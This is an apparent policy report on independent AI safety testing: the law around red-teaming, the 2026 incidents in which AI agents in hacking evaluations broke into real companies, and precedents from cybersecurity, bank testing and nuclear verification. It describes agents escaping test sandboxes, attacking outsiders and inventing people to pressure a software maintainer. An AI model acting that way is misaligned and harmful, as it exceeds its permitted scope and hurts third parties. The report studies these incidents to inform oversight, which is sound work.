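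American copyright law adds another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get round technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Supporters of outside AI testing asked the Copyright Office for an exemption and did not get one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption probably remains illegal when the research has a purpose other than security. As under the Justice Department's policy, researchers who look for bias or dangerous advice have less protection than those who look for ways to break in.

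A private body can therefore test a public model's safeguards on its own with a low risk of prosecution in the United States, but it needs the developer's permission to be safe from a ban or a lawsuit.

### Nuclear data and dangerous pathogens

The developer's permission makes no difference where the law restricts the material itself. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The government interprets this rule as covering people who work the information out from public sources. If an evaluator asks a model for a weapon design and the answer is correct, the evaluator may be holding a secret. Only someone with a security clearance can tell a correct answer from a harmless wrong one. A private body therefore needs the state as a partner for this work.

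The law controls pathogens themselves more than questions about them. An American laboratory must register with the federal government before it holds a listed pathogen, and the government vets the people who handle it. A British laboratory must notify the Home Office before holding one. A private evaluator can usually ask a model about pathogens and pay experts to mark the answers without registering or notifying the government, though the developer's terms and export controls still apply.

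Testers can often avoid listed organisms by using harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that could use only the internet. The novices attempted tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

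About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered people a little or helped them a great deal. So few people finished that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, and the models were over a year old by autumn 2026. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology questions did not, in 2025, turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show that current models are equally harmless.

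Private funders carry more of the responsibility for a trial like this than they would for a government study. US federal rules on human-subjects research apply mainly to work that federal agencies fund or regulate, so a foundation or developer that pays for a laboratory trial may have to make its funding conditional on independent ethics review. It also needs to decide beforehand who will check that the tasks are safe to teach to beginners and who will choose which details to leave out of the published paper.

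### Abuse imagery and the British scheme

Testers have no harmless substitute to use when checking whether a model will produce sexual images of children. If the model produces one, the tester has made something that is illegal to make or possess. DIGIT reports that this liability kept developers in Britain from testing their models for such images, so people could remove the images only after someone had created them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated images of this kind in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

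In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment that lets ministers create a defence against the relevant offences through regulations. According to the government's policy paper, the defence would cover people authorised by the Secretary of State. These could be developers or charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The permission covers only the named body, so a volunteer who ran the same test at home would still commit a crime.

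The government had no power to authorise testers until the Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, though some early coverage, including DIGIT's, described it as having already approved them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page confirms the date of Royal Assent, and the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. Even once the Act is in force, ministers have to make the regulations and then authorise a particular tester. A charity that started work on the strength of the Act alone would risk prosecution.

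This approach could be useful for other restricted material, because the state can choose competent testers and attach conditions without doing the testing itself. A charity also no longer has to rely on a prosecutor's goodwill. But a defence protects only the tester. It doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a model or fix one that fails, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The approach also suits imagery better than hacking. An authorised tester can lock an illegal image away and delete it, whereas an agent that escapes a hacking test can harm outsiders, and the tester's defence would not compensate them.

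### Promises not to sue

When the developer is the only obstacle to a test, it can remove that obstacle by promising not to act against the tester. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to close their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher trying to get bomb-making instructions out of a model looks the same to the developer as someone who wants to build a bomb. They suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, and that developers should let researchers appeal against a ban.

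*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer to receive reports with legal protection for the sender, and a shared centre to pass reports on, since a phrasing that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that ordinary software testing has settled rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that for AI flaws he had no such process beyond writing a paper and putting it online.

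Another speaker, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, wanted the law to explicitly cover research on bias and harmful outputs. He added that examples of research abandoned for fear of the law would help make the case, which suggests that campaigners had few to offer. The law is uncertain, but nobody has shown how much good research that uncertainty prevents.

Since then, Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 have offered rewards for getting past particular safeguards, but only to participants they chose. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find software flaws, launched a standard promise that any organisation can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as giving researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that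 the promise builds on the Justice Department's policy and the company's earlier promise for ordinary security research. It extends to AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour, which the government's policy does not clearly cover.

Such a promise binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for their own systems. Several times in 2026, models got into outsiders' systems during tests that developers had approved.

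### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a private Israeli company that tests models for the largest developers. In its hacking exercises, a model attacks a fictional company and has to find information hidden on that company's network. Developers often supply the model without its usual safeguards to learn the worst it could do. The network should be a simulation with no outside connection. In 2026, Irregular's simulation had an open connection to the internet, and models from four developers used it.

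After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest from April. In the most serious, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then identified the target as real and stopped.

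Irregular built the simulated network and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, which told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, which Anthropic blames on a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, but missed this one because the real website was little known. Irregular now plans to agree each exercise's set-up with customers in writing. Neither company tested the connection before starting or watched the runs closely enough to notice it.

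Their accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have been summarising loosely, but the difference matters because faults in several scenarios would suggest that nobody was checking, not just that someone made one mistake. An outside reviewer with the transcripts could settle the question. In July, Anthropic promised that METR would carry out such a review, but at the end of August it was still planning it.

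The other three developers learned of their cases from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a model that exploited a weakness in a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. A day later Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked an outside company. Meta's statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

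Google waited longest to disclose its incidents. In May, its Gemini model entered three companies' systems by guessing a password or using login details it found in public. Irregular told Google in late July, but the public learned only in September, from the Wall Street Journal. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop in each case, but only after entering. Google's reasoning covers only how the model behaved, but other developers and testers also had an interest in knowing how far the faulty test had spread.

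| Test | How the model reached the internet | How the developer or institute found out | Who told the victims | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Its own review, 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 27 July; it had not yet reached one of the three by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, run by Irregular | The same | Irregular, 29 July | OpenAI says they know, but not who told them | 4 August |
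| Meta, run by Irregular | The same | Irregular, late July | Irregular says it made sure that victims knew | 5 August |
| Google, run by Irregular | The same | Irregular, late July | Google says it made sure that they knew | September, after a press report |
| UK AI Security Institute | Switched on deliberately | Its own security alarm, 28 July | The institute | 4 August |

Adding up the developers' figures would probably overstate the number of victims, since Irregular says models from several customers attacked the same website. None of the companies has named the victims. That spares the victims embarrassment and further attacks, but outsiders have no way to check the developers' claims about the damage.

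Critics put much of the blame on haste. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times (*Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms*, 2026) that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and that in Anthropic's case "they just built a really bad jail". Irregular's own account partly supports his argument. The firm says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of tests involving thousands of runs. The break-ins were hard to find because, by its account, they happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced runs, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of simulated attacks. Checking whether a supposedly sealed network could reach the internet would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

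### The British institute's test

A state tester made a comparable mistake in the same weeks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

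AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. It also hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. METR found the same condition behind the attack on Hugging Face.

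The government institute was no better than the private firm at containing its agents, but it noticed problems much sooner. The misconduct began on 25 July, a security alarm detected it on 28 July, and staff had stopped every run within an hour. The Irregular cases went unnoticed for up to three months. AISI's faster detection may have been partly luck, because the alarm was a general one for unusual data transfers, not one built to monitor the test.

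AISI told GitHub, where most of this took place, and helped it remove what the agent had left behind. AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before it published its account. After the incident, Parliament could question a minister about AISI's test, but not about Irregular's contracts. Even so, both testers gave the public much the same thing, a voluntary account written by the organisation that made the mistake.

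### Who pays for the damage

Irregular calls the developers its customers, so the companies whose models it tests also pay it. Anthropic says it is working with the organisations it reached to repair the damage, and Irregular says it is still addressing "any impact". Neither company's account mentions compensation for the victims, or any claim or penalty against Irregular.

On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She asked when Meta first detected the break-in, when it told the victim, whether its staff had watched the test in real time and who at Meta may approve a test with reduced safeguards. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer, but a senator's letter can't compel a reply or award a victim anything.

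OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Criminal charges look less likely. Legal experts told Tucker (2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*) that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, since nothing suggests that the companies designed their models to hack other networks. Irregular and its customers are in an even better position, because they believed that the models were attacking a simulation.

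A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the tester or developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss, but doesn't have to prove intent. American courts often limit claims for purely financial losses. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, not intending what the tiger does but knowing that it could happen. On that view, what a company knew beforehand matters most. In April 2026 Anthropic and Irregular could still argue that nobody expected a model to mistake the real internet for an exercise, but a tester who leaves an internet connection open after July would find that very hard to argue.

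A court would also have to divide the blame. Irregular left the connection open. Anthropic removed the safeguards that, by its own account, would have blocked the behaviour, and it told the model something false about its surroundings. The website that several models attacked had poor security, and a defendant would certainly raise this. A contract between developer and tester can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue either one. A foundation that only gives a tester a grant is usually less likely to be held liable than a developer, because it doesn't supply the model or design the exercise, but its risk increases if it starts directing the work.

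The larger obstacle for a victim is finding out that a break-in happened. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed theirs. If Anthropic had never searched its records, the two organisations could not have claimed compensation. The companies they would be suing also hold the transcripts that would prove their case.

For now, the developers are setting the rules. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, then resumed them on new terms. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to keep them off the internet by default and to verify this before each test. Testers should also check that the task can be solved, monitor the model as it works, and tell it "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access",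 because the second statement may be false.

These precautions address the summer's mistakes fairly precisely, and a developer can enforce them by withholding its models. But they bind only testers who need that developer's cooperation, and Anthropic wrote them without an outside body to judge whether they are enough. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how quickly the parties report an incident. Neither company's plan includes insurance or a fund for people whose systems a test damages.

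## How has cybersecurity let private parties act?

Anthropic wrote its own rules for the firms that test its models. People in cybersecurity have had longer to work out who should set such rules. Private cybersecurity companies seize criminals' infrastructure and hack into banks to test their defences, and a judge, the system's owner or a financial supervisor usually decides beforehand how far they may go.

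| Arrangement | Who authorises it | Who carries it out | Who pays | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a network of infected computers | A judge | The company that sued, with firms the judge orders to help | The company that sued | Innocent users lose service, and their provider can go to court |
| Looking for software flaws | The owner, for live systems; often nobody, for software on the researcher's own machine | Researchers | Their employer, or the owner through rewards | Criminals learn of a flaw before the owner fixes it |
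| Attack test on a bank | The bank, usually at its supervisor's request | Accredited private testers | The bank | The bank halts the test and deals with the damage |
| Hacking back at an attacker | Nobody | The victim, or a firm it hires | The victim | The victim risks prosecution and lawsuits |

### Seizing a botnet through the courts

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The infected machines often get their instructions by looking up particular domain names. Whoever takes over those names can cut the criminals off without touching the machines. Microsoft used an ordinary civil lawsuit to do this.

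Its first target was Waledac, a botnet that could once send more than 1.5 billion spam messages a day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet*. A company can't sue on behalf of the general public, so Microsoft first collected evidence that the botnet was harming its own business. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (2010) reports about 651 million attempted connections from Waledac to its Hotmail service between 3 and 21 December 2009. The company then sued 27 unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia and asked for a temporary restraining order without telling them, because any warning would have given them a chance to move the botnet to new domains. Nobody was known to have tried this against a worldwide malware attack before, according to the ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*.

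To get such an order, a company must persuade the judge that it will probably win the case, that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and that the order would do more good than damage. An order made without notice to the defendant normally lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it. Federal rules also generally require the company to put up money as security to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains.

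The judge granted the order on 22 February 2010, requiring Verisign, the company that runs the register of .com names, to lock 277 domains. Hack-igations (2011), a legal blog, asked whether Verisign's steps might have counted as hacking without the order. They probably would not have, since Verisign was changing its own register, but disabling hundreds of domains on another company's word would have been a large legal risk.

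The court later gave Microsoft the domains permanently. Acohido (2010) reported the ruling in September in *Microsoft gets legal might to take down spam botnets*, while Boscovich, in *DNS Abuse*, dates the final default order to 27 October. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's digital crimes unit, estimates that the operation cut off between 70,000 and 90,000 computers from the botnet.

Those computers stayed infected, and the seizure gave Microsoft no right to change them. eWeek reported that 58,000 internet addresses were still infected at the end of August, down from 64,000 in late July. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) describes how the company passed the addresses to internet providers, which contacted their customers and helped them clean their machines. Microsoft also can't punish anyone. After winning a civil case in 2011 against the operators of another botnet, Rustock, it handed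 its evidence to the FBI.

The company has since used this method against people who misuse AI. In December 2024 it sued a group in the same Virginia court for using stolen access keys to get past the safeguards on its AI services, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on.

### The No-IP seizure

In 2014 Microsoft used the same procedure and cut off a very large number of innocent No-IP users. No-IP, owned by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives a fixed name to computers whose internet addresses keep changing, so that people can reach a small website or home camera. Criminals also used it to control infected machines. On 30 June a federal judge in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reports that Microsoft did not notify No-IP first.

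Microsoft planned to filter the traffic so that its servers would answer requests for legitimate names and refuse requests for names that malware used (The Register, 2014). Almost immediately, the servers stopped answering many legitimate requests. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that nearly 5 million names stopped working, which left 1.8 million customer websites and devices unreachable. The Register gives a lower figure of up to four million systems. The last users got their service back after nearly a week. According to The Register, the seizure also disrupted the criminals significantly.

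The digital-rights group EFF argued that 99.6 per cent of the traffic Microsoft blocked was legitimate, and that Microsoft had assured the court such traffic would get through. A reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center quotes another assurance from the court papers, that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because it earned no known income from its free service. No-IP says its paid service used the same domains, but it couldn't tell the judge this because it didn't know about the hearing.

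The two companies settled within days. In a joint statement quoted in Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit*, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks was "not knowingly involved" with the malware. It also apologised to No-IP's customers. The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft paid for the damage. According to No-IP, Vitalwerks' chief executive, Dan Durrer, said he hoped the case would help Congress create a better process.

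Secrecy made much more sense against Waledac's anonymous operators, who would have fled if warned, than against No-IP, an established company with a known address. The judge could have heard No-IP in private without alerting the criminals. Someone independent could also have checked whether Microsoft's servers could handle the load, since a judge cannot easily test an applicant's technical promises when nobody at the hearing disputes them.

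### Finding flaws and publishing them

People can usually look for flaws in software without a judge's permission. They can study many programs on their own computers, subject to copyright rules on digital locks, and website owners often publish policies on what outsiders may test. Deciding how to disclose a flaw is harder, because a description that helps the maker fix it also helps criminals exploit it.

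Private researchers who find a software flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If a fix arrives in time, the team usually gives people another 30 days to install it before publishing details. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after it reports a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details.

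Disclosure deadlines can cause friction between researchers and software makers. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release its fix, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft complained that Google was putting customers at risk to make a point. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had already scheduled a fix.

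There is some evidence that the pressure works. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Google collected these figures itself. Companies were also improving their security for other reasons, so the deadline can't explain the whole drop.

Google pays for Project Zero and competes with several of the companies whose products the team examines, which is a conflict of interest. The team applies the same published disclosure deadline to Google's own products, and outsiders can compare the dates. This limits favouritism in how the team treats a flaw, but not in which products it examines.

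Owners can also pay outsiders directly through a *bug bounty*, a published offer of rewards for flaws. The owner lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use, so a researcher who stays within the list has permission. The owner may also make silence a condition of payment. Uber used its bounty programme to hide a data theft from the public and the regulator. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million of its users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign agreements stating, falsely, that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time of the payment, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation.

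### Attack tests on banks

The most tightly organised attacks by private testers are on banks. Since 2014, British financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a bank's live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists three occasions for a test: the regulator requests one as part of normal supervision, the bank volunteers, or the regulator wants to check repairs after something has gone wrong.

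A CBEST test usually takes nine to twelve months and starts with a letter from the regulator. The bank then forms a control group, a handful of people who run the test and keep it secret from everyone else, including the staff who defend the bank's systems. Members must be senior enough to stop those staff from calling the police about an attack the bank ordered. The regulator must approve any change to the group's membership.

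The regulator and the bank then set the scope of the test. The regulator names the most important services, such as payments, and the bank proposes the computer systems behind them. They agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as gaining access to a system that can alter payments. The bank must then hire two accredited companies, one to study who might attack it and how, and another to carry out the attack. The Bank of England won't let a test continue until the bank confirms that the contracts are in place. The testers must also have permission for every system in scope to avoid breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

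During the attack, the testers usually report each week to the control group and the regulator. The control group can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. If the attack is meant to be destructive, the testers may stop once they could do the damage. If the testers get stuck, the bank can help them past the obstacle, because they have about 14 weeks and a real criminal might have months. The final report must record this help.

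The bank and the testers must each report misconduct by the other to a body outside their contract. A bank could cheat by leaving a weak system out of scope, warning its defenders or pressing the testers to soften their report, and testers who suspect this must tell the regulator. The bank must report any manipulation by the testers to CREST, the industry body that administers their accreditation.

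The bank sends the regulator the attack report after removing names and technical details that the regulator doesn't need, but the regulator can demand the drafts and the material behind them. The testers also score how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, and the bank can't vet those scores before the regulator gets them. The test has no pass mark. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator monitors it for six to twelve months or longer. The public and other banks see only anonymous lessons, which the Bank of England (2024) publishes each year.

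Accreditation is demanding. Pen Test Partners, one of the testing firms, says in *CBEST Red Teaming* that the certified specialists who lead an attack need 14,000 hours of experience in breaking into systems (about seven years of full-time work), including 4,000 hours at financial institutions. Few companies qualify. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* reported 16. Such a small group is easier to supervise, but its members may also charge more and think alike.

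A commentator in Professional Security described CBEST tests as limited assessments of a single point in time, while noting that 13 of them had found 469 tactics that worked. Testers therefore often got past banks' defences, but finding out whether the tests made banks safer would require comparing tested banks with similar untested ones.

### The European version

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, started a similar scheme in 2016, according to its *TIBER-EU Implementation Document TCT-DNB* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) turned it into a common framework called TIBER-EU. Countries choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but an EU law on financial firms' digital resilience, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires institutions chosen by the authorities to undergo such tests. Institutions must normally do so at least once every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

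The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives each test a manager from the public authority, who guides the bank but doesn't run the test. The ECB strongly encourages authorities not to choose the bank's own supervisors as test managers, so that the bank can concentrate on learning from the test. A manager who finds foul play, gross negligence or a serious lapse in secrecy can refuse to certify the test. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but supervisors in other countries won't accept the result, so the bank may have to go through another test.

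The bank is responsible for any harm. Its contracts with the testers must protect the parties, for example with promises to cover each other's losses. They also forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, enter systems outside the agreed scope, or reveal the results without permission. The bank must check that the testers have no conflict of interest. It can use its own staff as attackers only in exceptional cases and with the manager's approval, and the largest banks can't use them at all.

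In both schemes the bank chooses and pays the testers, so they have the same reason to please their client as any auditor. The supervisors reduce this conflict of interest by deciding who may sell the service and by seeing the findings themselves.

### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the Colorado security company Coalfire to test its security for $75,000, but nobody settled these matters in advance. Shortly after midnight one night in September 2019, Coalfire testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police.

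DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, say that six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived and had them arrested. They spent the night in jail and faced felony charges with sentences of up to seven years.

The Associated Press (2019) found that the contract described physical tests of buildings and named the Dallas County Courthouse, although the state was saying it had hired Coalfire only to test electronic access to court records. But the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a neutral summary of a hearing held weeks later, shows how much the contract left open. The contract allowed lockpicking, which court officials said they had expected only inside areas the courts controlled. It required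 approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for it. DeMercurio and Wynn say the courts specifically asked for secret entry after hours. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it.

The larger mistake was about who could give permission. The Judicial Branch could authorise tests of its own data and offices, but the courthouse also held county offices, and the county sheriff was responsible for its security. Nobody had told the county about the test. In 2015, before an earlier job, the courts had told Coalfire that the courts did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. A law firm the courts hired to investigate found that the contract was ambiguous and that the courts had managed the work poorly, according to the Associated Press (2019).

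Prosecutors reduced the charges, then dropped them in January 2020, but the testers' lawsuit against the county and the sheriff lasted until 21 January 2026, when they settled for $600,000. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by their lawyer, Diaz (2026), calls the case a "turf war" between the sheriff and the courts. It notes that the Judicial Branch was legally immune, so it paid the testers nothing even though it had ordered the test. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. It suggests that the county expected trouble at a trial, but no court decided whether the Judicial Branch could authorise anyone to enter a county building at night.

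Iowa's courts responded by forbidding break-ins and after-hours entry in security tests. KIOS reports that lawyers now have to review such contracts and that court administrators have to consult local officials. Consulting local officials would have prevented the arrests. The ban on break-ins goes further than it needed to, since real burglars break in after hours too. DeMercurio and Wynn argue that the state has given up the kind of test that exposed its weaknesses.

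### Hacking back

Some victims of hacking want to break into the attacker's computers to recover stolen files or stop the attack. In the United States, this is still a crime for private parties because the hacking law has no exception for victims. A company may only block an attacker and monitor activity on its own network.

The main argument for changing this is speed. Thieves can copy a stolen database in minutes, while the police may take months to act, particularly if the server is abroad. Security companies also often know more about an attack than the authorities do.

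The main objection to hacking back is that victims often identify the wrong computer. Attackers work through machines they have taken over, so a bank that strikes back may damage a hospital that is also a victim. Striking back might also provoke a foreign government or ruin a police investigation. Even if Congress legalised hacking back, an American company that entered a server in Britain could still break British law.

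Representative Tom Graves proposed a limited exception in 2017 and again in 2019. His bill would have let a victim who had notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or destroy the victim's stolen files. It would have protected the victim from prosecution, but not from a lawsuit by the innocent owner of a computer the victim entered. Congress passed neither version.

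In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill reviving the idea of letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private ships attack enemy vessels. The bill would let the president commission private people to act against cybercriminals and would require them to post a bond. That would at least make a public official responsible for choosing the attackers and setting limits. The same month Google said it was setting up a unit to disrupt criminal operations legally. The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised incentives for companies that help to identify and disrupt hostile networks. Officials are showing more interest in private action than in earlier years, but neither a company's plans nor a White House strategy can create an exception to the hacking law. For now, a company that wants to disable someone else's infrastructure still has to persuade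 a court, the owner or the police.

### How far a bank test resembles an AI test

In a security test of a bank, the testers either reach a defined target, such as the payment system, or fail to, and everyone agrees in advance what counts as reaching it. Many AI tests address a much more open question, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. If the model performs badly, the tester may just have prompted it in the wrong way.

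Hacking exercises for AI agents look more like bank tests because they do have a target, but the attackers in a bank test are experienced people who know they could go to prison for entering the wrong company's network. A written scope is enough to restrain most professionals. The break-ins during Irregular's exercises show that an AI agent also needs a technical barrier.

AI testing also lacks a supervisor with power over the company being tested. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had to negotiate the scope with OpenAI alone. Under CBEST, the regulator would have helped set the scope, received the findings and checked the repairs.

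Accreditation would be hard to copy quickly. Hardly anybody could have spent 14,000 hours testing capable AI agents, because such agents haven't existed for long enough. A rule requiring years of experience would admit either nobody or people whose experience was in something else. An accrediting body could start with what it can already check, such as whether a firm isolates its test network and protects unreleased models.

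Private evaluators and developers could adopt other parts of the bank schemes without waiting for a law. They could give a small group the authority to halt a test, list forbidden acts in the contract, and settle who pays if an outsider suffers damage. They could also agree on a third party to receive the full findings, even if the public doesn't, and to hear complaints from evaluators under pressure to soften a report. A foundation could make its grants conditional on these terms, though a developer could still refuse them.

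Another simple precaution, drawn from the Iowa case, is to find out who controls every system a test might touch and get permission from each of them. Nobody could list all those people for a test of an AI agent with open internet access, because the agent could touch almost anything. This supports Anthropic's rule of keeping such tests offline by default.

Disclosure deadlines carry over less well to AI. A software maker can usually write a fix within 90 days and send it to all users. An AI developer may only be able to make a dangerous answer less frequent, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing the details on a fixed date could help attackers for as long as anyone uses the model. Evaluators could still copy Project Zero's newer practice and announce that they have reported a serious problem, to whom and when, while keeping the method secret.

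## What has private money done in nuclear security and biosecurity?

Private groups have paid for work in nuclear security and biosecurity despite tight government control, usually because a government lacked the money, the legal authority or the will to do it. Governments control bomb material and dangerous viruses more tightly than hacking tests because failures are harder to reverse. A bank can usually restore its computers after a security test goes wrong, but stolen bomb material is hard to recover and a virus that has escaped from a laboratory cannot be recaptured.

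### American seismometers near a Soviet test site

By 1986 the Soviet Union had paused its nuclear tests and wanted the United States to stop testing too. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said nobody could verify a ban, according to a press report from that July, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Seismologists can detect an underground explosion by the tremors it causes, but small explosions are easier to detect from nearby, and the United States had no instruments near the Soviet test site.

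On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, negotiated an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the main aim as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. NRDC also wanted better estimates of the size of Soviet tests, which the two governments had agreed to keep below 150 kilotons.

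Researchers from three American universities had the first station running in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Soviet leadership formally approved the project the same day. In its decision, *On building seismic stations* (1986), it told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the government supported the scientists' agreement, and told the academy to assemble a team.

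NRDC's partner was a scientific body, but the Soviet government decided where the Americans could go and what they could measure. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the government had not yet decided in July whether they could record Soviet tests once the pause ended. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist in charge, thought Soviet officials might not want Americans to measure the blasts precisely. The planned stations in Nevada depended on the American government, which controlled who could enter the country.

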